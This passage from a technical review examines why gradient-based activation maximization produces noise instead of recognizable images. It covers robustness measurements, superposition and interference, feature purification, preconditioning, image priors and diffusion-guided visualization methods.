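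Two measurements in the appendices are consistent with this interpretation. For standard CIFAR10 networks, the variances of the samples along their principal directions cluster near 0.1, close to the variance of untouched static (1/12 ≈ 0.083). The samples also have an almost flat frequency spectrum, like static and unlike natural images.

A different choice of starting images could give a different dimension, even with the same network and the same high-confidence set. If every run began with the same gray image, the basic procedure would always return the same sample, and the measured dimension would be zero. If the runs began with plain colors, which differ in only three numbers, the samples would vary in at most three dimensions.

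The appendices only partly address the choice of starting images. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement from photographs and found slightly shorter distances than from static, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This supports the claim that the high-confidence set also comes close to natural images, but they did not repeat the dimension measurement from photographs. They also checked whether a million samples were enough and found that the participation ratio had leveled off for CIFAR10 but was still rising for CLIP and the standard ImageNet network. Even where the estimate is stable, it shows only that this procedure has produced enough samples, and another procedure could give a different result.

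The word "dimension" is also a problem here. A network's probability changes continuously with the pixels, so if an image scores above 0.9, all images close enough to it do too. Any nonempty set of high-confidence images is therefore full-dimensional in the strict sense, even for a robust network. The set of images that people recognize as cats is full-dimensional too, because people still recognize a cat when a photograph has a little static in every pixel. Natural photographs of cats are a much narrower set than the images a person would accept as a cat, so comparing them with everything a network accepts exaggerates the gap between networks and people.

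These objections apply less to the distance result, which matters more for activation maximization. However large the high-confidence set is, a standard network becomes confident very near a typical static image, so an ascent that starts from static can reach high confidence without passing through anything that resembles a natural image.

### Eighteen networks of different robustness

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They predicted that the high-confidence sets of more robust networks would have lower dimension and lie farther from random images. They measured robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when a combination of strong attacks may change each color value by up to 8/255.

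Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, although their developers had not trained them to reduce it. The nearest-neighbor dimension of the most robust networks was about 150. Both values are still far above those for natural images, which are about 10 and 24, respectively. The squared distance from random static rose from nearly zero to about 600. Robust networks trained on ImageNet followed the same trends.

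The ascent started from the same kind of image for all of these networks, so comparing them is more informative than the figure for any single network. But the two trends are not independent evidence, because moving an image farther replaces more of the original static, and that alone lowers the measured dimension. For the most robust networks, little of the starting image may remain, since a squared distance of 600 is more than the 512 that separates two random images. The sampling also varied somewhat, because the ascent sometimes needed momentum or added noise to reach the threshold, mostly on the more robust networks. For two combinations of network and class, it never reached the threshold.

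The samples themselves show what the lower dimension looks like. Salvatore and colleagues displayed all ten classes for four networks:

| Robust accuracy | Recognizable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | About 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | None | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 for these classes |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 for these classes |

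Samples became recognizable only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. The second network resists attack on more than 40% of the test images, yet all its samples look like noise, so moderate robustness was not enough under this procedure. However, the ascent stopped at 90% confidence, and further steps might have made those images clearer.

Even samples that looked like animals had different overall statistics from photographs. Samples from more robust networks had less high-frequency content relative to low, but the decline with frequency was less steep than in natural images. The samples' main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. On ImageNet, samples from the lower-dimensional classes of robust networks had distinct textures, patches of consistent color and recognizable parts of objects, while samples from the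 standard network were indistinguishable from high-frequency noise.

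## Do features that share neurons make noise effective?

Noise may also work because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property of an image that the layer represents, such as a texture or the shape of an ear. Because the features share neurons, they overlap slightly, and activating one also affects others. This effect is called interference.

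### A numerical example

Suppose a layer of 400 neurons represents a target feature and 2,000 others. Each feature i has a direction f_i of length 1 in the 400-dimensional space of activations. If a_i is the strength of feature i in an image, the layer's activations are

h = Σ_i a_i f_i

The network detects the target feature t by measuring how far h extends along f_t:

f_t·h = a_t + Σ_{i≠t} a_i (f_t·f_i)

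The sum on the right is the interference. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but a 400-dimensional space has room for only 400 perpendicular directions. Two random directions in it typically overlap by about ±1/√400 = ±0.05.

Suppose a photograph contains 20 of the other features, each at strength 1. Their contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the interference is typically about √20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22. The network can filter this out by subtracting 0.5 before a ReLU, which then usually outputs zero unless the target feature is present.

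Suppose the strength of each of the 2,000 other features changes by 0.02, upward where its overlap with the target is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change contributes only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, but together they contribute 2, four times the threshold. Changes with random signs would contribute about 0.045. The aligned change has a total length of 0.02 × √2,000 ≈ 0.89. A change of that length to the target feature alone would contribute only 0.89, less than half as much as changing the unrelated features.

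Superposition can therefore be reliable on ordinary images and still fail under attack. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes this distinction for mathematical models of superposition. The models' reliability guarantees are averages over inputs chosen without regard to the features' directions, and do not hold against an adversary who knows those directions.

Gradient ascent exploits the overlaps automatically. The derivative of the target's response is 1 with respect to the target's own strength and ±0.05 with respect to the strength of each of the 2,000 other features. Each step raises the response in proportion to the sum of the squares of these derivatives, to which the target contributes 1 and the other features contribute 2,000 × 0.05² = 5. Five-sixths of the rise therefore comes from features unrelated to the target. For random directions, this 5-to-1 ratio equals the number of other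 features divided by the number of neurons.

### What the push looks like in pixels

If each feature responds to a pattern of pixels p_i, the gradient at the pixels is

p_t + Σ_{i≠t} (f_t·f_i) p_i

In the example, this is the target's pattern plus 2,000 unrelated patterns, each with a random sign and scaled to one-twentieth of its full strength. None of the 2,000 would stand out. But if all the patterns are perpendicular and were equally strong before scaling, the 2,000 together are about 2.2 times as strong as the target's pattern. This would fit Olah and colleagues' observation that a neuron's real feature can appear amid the noise.

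Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Gorton and Lewis extended the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) to explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. In their account, an attack works through many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

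Neuron sharing explains the lack of a recognizable pattern better than it explains the high spatial frequency. Adding smooth patterns gives another smooth pattern, which would look more like clouds than static. The fine detail must therefore come from the features or from something else, such as strides and pooling.

Gorton and Lewis also argue that the effect compounds over layers. A small change to the pixels slightly activates many features in the first layer, and these can interfere with features in the next. If interference doubled the effect of a change at each of five layers, the final effect would be 32 times as large. An attacker would probably achieve less, because a single change to the pixels would have to produce well-aligned pushes in all five layers at once.

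### Interventions in a toy network

To test whether superposition causes vulnerability, Gorton and Lewis used a small network based on Elhage and colleagues' design. Its input x is a list of 100 feature strengths. The network compresses the list into 20 hidden units, h = Wx, and then reconstructs it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimizes the mean squared difference between x and x′. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so W gives the exact overlaps between features. The columns for learned features have lengths close to 1, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of features the network represents. Dividing this sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

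The amount of superposition depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Rare features seldom appear together, so they cause little interference when they overlap. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the probability that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each network with one gradient step that changed the input by 10% of the average input length.

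Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs with opposite directions. In such a pair, activating one feature pushes the other below zero, and the ReLU removes the negative value. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with Elhage and colleagues' attack, which they calculated directly from the weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

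Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and leave an attacker fewer paths through the network.

They also tested the reverse effect by training networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In a comparison of one standard and one robust network, the average interference between different features was about twice as large in the standard one. Attacks on the standard network activated many overlapping features at once, while the robust network responded similarly to attacked and ordinary inputs. Robust networks were often even harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps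 must matter as well as their number.

The second experiment shows that adversarial training reduces superposition, but not that this reduction makes the network robust. Giving up fragile features could cause both the reduction and the robustness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this possibility in the same toy network, using 30 strong features with values up to 6 and 70 faint ones, with values up to 0.2, that stood in for non-robust features. Under adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested, including the two where ordinary training kept every feature.

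The experiment's design makes this outcome likely. At the highest sparsity, an attack of 10% of the average input has a length of about 1, roughly five times the maximum strength of a faint feature. The faint features also contribute little to the reconstruction error, so dropping them barely increases it. Elimadi notes that this reconstruction task is much simpler than classifying real images. Still, the experiment shows how superposition could decline as a side effect of adversarial training.

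### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis also studied four versions of the image classifier ResNet18, trained on ImageNet. One was standard, and the other three had learned to resist changes with an L2 norm of up to 1, 3 and 5 respectively. To look for superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a large dictionary of learned features, using only a few at a time. The reconstructions were consistently more accurate for the more robust networks, whether the autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time.

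This evidence is indirect for two reasons. First, nobody knows the true features of ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis could not calculate its superposition from the weights as in the toy network. They used reconstruction error instead, reasoning that a small dictionary has more trouble with a larger number of overlapping features. Second, they could not change superposition in ResNet18 without changing anything else. The experiment therefore tests only whether robustness affects reconstruction error, not whether superposition makes the network vulnerable.

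They knew of no other change that would reduce the reconstruction error. But robust training might make activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped. The paper's description of the setup is also inconsistent, since the layer widths it lists, from 256 to 2,048, are those of ResNet50 rather than ResNet18.

A further experiment counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active, on average, for ordinary and attacked images:

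| Part of ResNet18 | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Compounding interference would explain the sharp increase in the last stage under the multi-step attack. However, the comparison did not include random changes of the same size, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might need more features to describe any unusual activation, whether or not interference caused it.

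### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) asked whether the overlaps determine which perturbations succeed. They first built an artificial task in which each input is a list of numbers, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the list into m hidden units and computes a score for each of k classes. When m is smaller than k, the directions that represent the classes must overlap.

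For this network, the most effective way to make class t overtake class s is to change the input in the direction

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W_e contains the weights that compress the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions of the two classes. The change to each piece of evidence depends on how much its class overlaps with t and s, so the attack also alters evidence for unrelated classes.

Attacks found by gradient steps pointed in nearly the predicted direction. Their cosine similarity with it, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 hidden units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units. This mainly confirms the algebra, because the gradient of a linear network's score difference is exactly the predicted direction.

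Removing the overlap is a stronger test. When the number of hidden units equaled the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. An attack counted as successful only if the prediction changed while the correct answer, recalculated from the altered evidence, stayed the same. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes left that class's evidence unchanged.

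Overlaps may also help explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues compared networks trained on the same kind of data from different starting weights. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. A pattern of correlations covering all the classes made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% transferred. Networks trained on photographs may share overlaps because the photographs contain the same correlations.

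The researchers then trained vision transformers on four image datasets with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes that were neither its starting point nor its target. The table shows the correlation between these predictions and the perturbation's actual push on each class score:

| Dataset | Narrow layer 20% as wide as the number of classes | 30% | 50% | 100% |
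|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The correlation is partly unavoidable in the narrowest networks. If ten class scores depend on only two numbers, raising one score shifts the others in a nearly fixed pattern. This bottleneck also reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% at full width.

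Without an added bottleneck, the correlation on CIFAR10 was only 0.14 under light weight decay. Stronger weight decay confined the activations to fewer directions and raised the correlation to 0.79. Overlap between classes therefore appears to explain little of the perturbation in an ordinary ten-class network. It could matter more on ImageNet, where ResNet18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The main experiments covered only the class directions at the end of the network, but activation maximization often targets hidden units. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

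### Feature purification

An earlier theory describes a similar weakness that arises without superposition. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, modeled each image as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, plus noise. They argued that ordinary training gives each hidden neuron one main feature and a "dense mixture", a small amount of many others. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarizes the weights of a neuron as

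w = Θ(1)·M_j + Σ_{j′≠j} Θ(k/d)·M_{j′}

where M_j is the neuron's main feature, the other M_{j′} are the rest of the dictionary, d is its number of dimensions, and k is much smaller than d. Θ(1) means that the main feature keeps a substantial weight however large d is, while each of the others has a weight roughly proportional to k/d.

Suppose 10,000 other features each have a weight of 0.01. If a photograph contains 100 of them at strength 1 with random signs, together they add only about 0.1 to the neuron's response. Changing all 10,000 by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the response, adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, as much as the main feature at full strength. The perturbation would again combine thousands of faint, unrelated patterns.

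In this theory, adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the main feature, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call purification. They proved that purification happens in two-layer ReLU networks under their model of the data, and illustrated it with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR10. The proof does not extend to deep convolutional networks trained on photographs.

The dictionary features in the proof are perpendicular, so they don't need to share neurons, but the mixtures still build up during training. Unlike the leftover starting weights discussed in the previous section, the mixtures consist of features from the training images. Networks trained on the same data might therefore develop similar mixtures, which would help perturbations transfer.

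### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should generally reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it can do the opposite. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated p_i, the share of the autoencoder's total activation that belongs to feature i. The effective number of features is

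F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

F is 4 when four features are equally active, but about 1.2 when one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated with the correct values (r = 0.94).

Bereska and colleagues applied it to image classifiers of different sizes. For tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, sometimes doubling it. For tasks with ten classes, it often reduced the number, by as much as 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. The researchers suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to discard some.

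In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew up to fourfold. This is direct evidence that the reduction is not universal in image networks. It may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results, because ResNet18 has less spare capacity when it classifies 1,000 ImageNet classes than when it classifies ten.

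The two studies also differ in that one measures reconstruction error and the other measures how activation is distributed among features. Bereska and colleagues warn that their count depends on how the autoencoder divides activations into features, so it is more useful for comparing networks than for finding an absolute number.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether networks that are easier for a sparse autoencoder to describe also work more simply. It compared two copies of the language model GPT-2 Small after further training on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words). One copy was trained normally, and the other with adversarial changes to the numbers that represent each token.

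The robust copy's activations were 2.65% easier to reconstruct, as measured by squared error. It also used 26% fewer features, 1,196 instead of 1,612, in a task that requires identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Elimadi then counted how many connections inside each model were needed to reproduce its behavior on the task:

| Share of behavior reproduced | Standard model | Robust model |
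|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model was simpler only when the selected connections had to reproduce nearly all of the behavior. These results partly support the link between robustness and simpler internal structure, but they show that reconstruction error alone is not enough to judge how simple that structure is. The experiment did not measure superposition directly or use images, so it is a reason to be cautious about the ResNet18 evidence but does not contradict it.

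### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, questioned whether superposition is as common as researchers had thought. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that most neurons in image and language networks are understandable on their own. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (counting positive and negative activations separately) have one main job, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

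*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports that individual neurons in language models have predictable roles that are easy to describe briefly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

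In the reply, inneratom-ai tested 23 open language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These findings don't carry over directly to images, because image networks have different components and an attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously.

Cammarata's essay covers image networks, including InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the classifier that Olah and colleagues visualized. A well-known InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as evidence of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. The summary also reports doubts from other researchers, including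 Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

Cammarata attributes the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's later layers to problems with its architecture and to weak visualization tools. When the architecture was improved but the model size and training data stayed the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If superposition is rare in InceptionV1, it is unlikely to be the main cause of the noise that Olah and colleagues obtained from that network.

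However, a neuron can have one clear role on photographs and still respond to many faint pushes. In the 400-neuron example, the target would appear to respond only to its own feature on ordinary photographs, yet the aligned push far exceeded the threshold. A more direct test would be to run unconstrained activation maximization on the improved networks. If their readable neurons still produced noise, the kind of superposition that makes neurons hard to interpret could not explain the noise.

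## Why does gradient ascent find noise before it finds a recognizable image?

Both recognizable patterns and thousands of faint, meaningless ones can raise an activation in a standard network. Gradient ascent favors the meaningless ones partly because it measures the size of a change pixel by pixel, and partly because the quantity it maximizes has no term for how likely an image is to occur.

### How the measure of distance affects the steepest direction

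A small change δ to the image raises the activation a by about ∇a·δ. The steepest direction gives the largest increase for a change of a given size, so it depends on how we measure size. Ordinary gradient ascent uses the L2 norm, which assigns a length of 100 to any change that brightens or darkens 10,000 color values by one step each, whether the result looks like a soft shadow or static.

The steepest direction depends on how we measure the size of a change. If we limit the largest change to any single color value, the steepest direction is sign(∇a), as in Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack. If we measure size as √(δᵀM⁻¹δ), where the matrix M sets how far a step of a given size can go in each direction, the steepest direction is M∇a. Multiplying the gradient by such a matrix is called preconditioning.

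*Feature Visualization* compares three of these directions for the same objective. All three raise the activation, but they look very different. Limiting the largest change produces more high-frequency content than the ordinary gradient does. Using a measure that treats a change as large if photographs rarely vary in that way produces less. To apply this measure, Olah and colleagues split the image into spatial frequencies, rescaled them so that each has equal energy in natural images, and removed the correlation between colors.

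Suppose an image can change in one meaningful direction, where the activation has a slope of 1, and in 10,000 noise directions, each with a slope of 0.05, and that all these directions are perpendicular. Plain gradient ascent with step size η moves the image by η in the meaningful direction and by 0.05η in each noise direction. If we instead describe each noise direction with a coordinate u, where changing u by 1 moves the image by 0.1, the slope with respect to u is only 0.005. A step then changes u by 0.005η, which moves the image by 0.0005η in that direction.

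| | Original coordinates | Rescaled coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the meaningful direction | η | η |
| Gain from all noise directions | 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05η = 25η | 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.0005η = 0.25η |
| Noise's share of the gain | 25/26, or 96% | 1/5 |
| Strength of the noise relative to the meaningful pattern | 5 | 0.05 |

Rescaling changes only how quickly the search moves in each direction. The maxima stay the same because rescaling does not rule out any image or change any image's activation.

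Preconditioning by frequency works the same way. Szokalski and Modrzejewski divide each component of the gradient by its frequency at every step, so a component with 100 times the frequency changes 1/100 as much for the same gradient. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* describes a similar scaling as a lower effective learning rate for high frequencies.

Zhu and Cangelosi credit the frequency representation itself with suppressing artifacts, but under plain gradient ascent the effect comes from how the frequency components are scaled. The Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a constant factor, so ascent on unscaled components moves the image in the same direction as ascent on pixels. Optimizers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size of each coordinate separately, can behave differently.

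### A faster route or a different destination?

If the activation has only one peak, preconditioning changes the order in which patterns appear but not the final image. Suppose that moving a distance z in a direction with initial slope s adds sz − z²/2 to the activation. This gain is largest at z = s. With a step size of η = 0.1, plain ascent covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step in every direction. The initial slope is five times as steep for the noise as for the meaningful pattern, so the noise is always five times as strong.

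In the rescaled coordinates, the meaningful pattern still covers a tenth of the remaining distance to its final strength at each step, but the noise covers only a thousandth. After 50 steps, the pattern has reached 99.5% of its final strength and the noise 4.9%, so the noise is about a quarter as strong as the pattern. After 5,000 steps, the noise has reached 99.3% and again dominates the image, so preconditioning produces a better-looking image only if the search stops early.

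A network's activation can have many peaks, and preconditioning can also change which one the search reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) illustrates this by minimizing (z² − 1)² separately for two numbers, x and y. The function has minima at 1 and −1. If x starts at 0.1 and y at −0.5, ordinary gradient descent takes x to 1 and y to −1. But if we write x = u + s and y = v + s and adjust u, v and s, any change to s moves both numbers. The gradient from y is large enough to move x below zero, and both end at −1. The minima are the same, but more starting points now lead to those where x and y agree.

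It is unclear which effect matters more for images. Olah and colleagues found that ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests it was moving slowly and had not reached a peak. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even without other constraints. The preconditioned images also looked much better and developed faster, although differences in settings made a fair comparison difficult.

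Preconditioning reduces high frequencies in the gradient, whereas blurring the image also removes real detail such as edges. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that high frequencies can still build up under preconditioning if the gradient consistently promotes them. So if a preconditioned search yields a recognizable image, the network responds to recognizable patterns that noise obscured in plain gradient ascent.

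### The missing image prior

A person looking at an optimized image usually wants to know which natural images excite the unit, not which image of any kind excites it most. Zhou and colleagues formulate this question in terms of probability distributions. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images, called the image prior. Among all distributions with an average activation of at least m, they look for the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is the distribution mentioned in the first section:

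q(x) = p(x)·exp(βa(x)) / Z

where β ≥ 0 grows with the required activation m, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

log q(x) = log p(x) + βa(x) − log Z

∇log q(x) = ∇log p(x) + β∇a(x)

Plain gradient ascent follows only ∇a(x), as if every combination of pixels were equally likely.

Suppose a photograph produces an activation of 10 and a noise image produces 14, but log p is 1,000 higher for the photograph. The noise image scores higher on activation alone, but when the score is β times the activation plus log p, it scores higher only if β is greater than 250.

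Zhou and colleagues also show that a penalty R(x) acts as a substitute for the prior p(x). Maximizing a(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(a(x))·exp(−λR(x)), where the second factor is the substitute prior. For the L2 penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, this factor describes images whose color values are independent normal variables. Such images look like static. The penalty discourages extreme values, but it treats a smooth image and a noisy one with the same L2 norm as equally plausible.

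For a linear unit with the activation w·x, the missing prior and the choice of distance come to nearly the same thing. Suppose natural images follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the color values vary and how they vary together. With β = 1, the prior and the activation together favor the image that maximizes

w·x − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x

which is x = Σw. Gradient ascent preconditioned with Σ moves in exactly this direction from a blank image. The difference is that the prior also determines where to stop, whereas preconditioned ascent on w·x continues indefinitely. In a deep network, the two can lead to different images, because a prior changes the maxima and a preconditioner does not.

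### The most probable image is not a typical one

Even with a perfect prior, the maximum of log p(x) + βa(x) may not resemble the images that the distribution usually produces. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Its density is highest at zero, but random samples almost always have a length close to √d. The probability that a sample is less than half that long is at most exp(−9d/64). For an image with 150,528 color values, this bound is e^(−21,168), so random sampling would practically never produce an image near the peak.

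The same thing happens with models of real images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduces a way to steer diffusion models toward images of especially high probability density. The results were blurry pictures, cartoon-like drawings or nearly blank images, depending on how early in generation the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons. In a test on photographs of faces, blurring always increased the density the model assigned, and stronger blurring increased it more. Across 1,344 images, some of them blurred, the estimated density had a 97% correlation with how little information each image contained, as measured by its compressed file size.

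These peaks are too smooth, whereas the images from unconstrained activation maximization are too noisy, so the difference between a peak and a typical sample cannot explain the noise by itself. It helps explain why an optimized image may still look exaggerated or unnatural after the noise is gone. Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q(x) instead of searching for a peak.

EnergyDPS begins with random noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it gradually. At each step, the model predicts the finished image, and the program computes a gradient for changing the current image to raise the unit's activation on that prediction. The program adds this gradient to the denoising step, so both the unit and the diffusion model's prior influence the image.

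The researchers tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3 and compared it with MACO and DiffExplainer. MACO is an activation-maximization method that constrains the strength of each spatial frequency. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate the feature. The researchers tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set shared a meaning, without knowing which method had produced the images.

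| Method | Activation | Human rating | GPT-5.4 rating | Gemini 3 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Activation alone evidently does not determine how recognizable an image is. MACO's images often contained high-frequency artifacts at about the same activation, even though MACO already constrains the frequencies. The diffusion model can make any image look more natural, but there would be no reason for four separate images to share a meaning unless the feature guided them. Still, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that the network really responds to, which is close to Ilyas and colleagues' objection.

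### Recognizable images from standard weights

A diffusion model has learned what objects look like, so it may contribute some of the content. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* provides a cleaner test because it uses no image generator. Fort and Whitaker started with ordinary CLIP models and optimized an image to match a text description, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". They represented the image as

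I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

where P_r is a layer with r × r pixels. The layers range from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, and the program enlarges them all to full size before adding them together. The tanh function keeps the final values between 0 and 1.

This representation is a form of preconditioning. Suppose there are just two layers, one with 224 × 224 pixels and one with 28 × 28, and enlarging the smaller layer copies each value to a block of 8 × 8 pixels. The gradient for a coarse value is then the sum of the gradients at 64 pixels. If all 64 are equal to g, one step moves each pixel by 64ηg through the coarse layer and by ηg through the fine one. The total is 65ηg, which is 65 times as far as ordinary ascent would move it. If half of the gradients are g and half are −g, their sum is zero and each pixel moves only through the fine layer.

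In the earlier example, suppose that within each block the meaningful pattern is constant and the noise averages to zero. The meaningful pattern then contributes 65η to the activation and the noise still contributes 25η, so the noise's share falls from 96% to 28%. The full-size layer can still produce any pattern of pixels, so the added layers do not exclude noisy images.

The method also changes the objective. At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, adds random noise, and averages their gradients. A pattern must therefore raise the objective at many positions, which also helps cancel checkerboards. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) explains that such alterations act as an image prior because altered versions of an image that matches a description should match it too.

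Adding noise to the input can suppress patterns that depend on precise pixel values, but not a response that stays linear over the range of the noise. For a linear unit, noise with mean zero leaves the average activation at w·x, so the gradient of that average is still w.

Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search:

| Layers of different sizes | Shifts and noise | Several CLIP models | Result |
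|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Adversarial pattern |
| No | Yes | Yes | Some structure, but no coherent image |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Natural-looking image |

Comparing the second row with the third isolates the effect of the layers. The first and second rows differ in two ways, but Fort and Whitaker report that using three models instead of one improved the images only marginally. They also say that the shifts and noise were crucial, and that neither these alterations nor the layers were enough alone. The comparison consists of example pictures, so it does not measure how much each part contributes.

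The full method took 100 steps and produced images with a frequency spectrum close to that of natural photographs, in which power falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the frequency. Layers of different sizes favor smooth images, but they contain no information about volcanoes or the Swiss flag, which the method could also produce, so that information must have come from the text prompts and CLIP. Standard weights can therefore be used to generate recognizable images as well as noise.

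Some CLIP models were particularly poor at producing images with this method, for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker also have no complete theory of why the layers prevent adversarial patterns. They added prompts to improve the results, for example to discourage CLIP from writing the description into the picture.

Wybitul and colleagues confirmed that the method does not need several models by applying it to one model at a time. They took Gemma 3 4B's internal representation of a word at a given layer and optimized an image until its representation at that layer pointed in a similar direction. They asked GPT-5 what each image showed, giving it the category as a hint. For images optimized at layer 1, GPT-5 recognized more than 50% of the animals, about 70% of the seasons and 50% of the activities, but almost none of the famous people or nationalities.

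These figures probably overstate how clear the images are to people. Wybitul and colleagues say that many of the images GPT-5 recognized would be hard for a person to identify. Some contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing. They did not test the layers, shifts and noise separately, and they biased the search toward a single object near the center.

At layers 15 and 20 of Gemma, recognition fell to nearly zero for almost every category. In a separate comparison that may explain this drop, Wybitul and colleagues measured how closely the model's representations of the words "apple" and "orange" matched its representations of 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of static. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words matched the static better than the photographs. InternVL 3 8B, another model that handles images and text, showed neither this reversal nor the drop in recognition.

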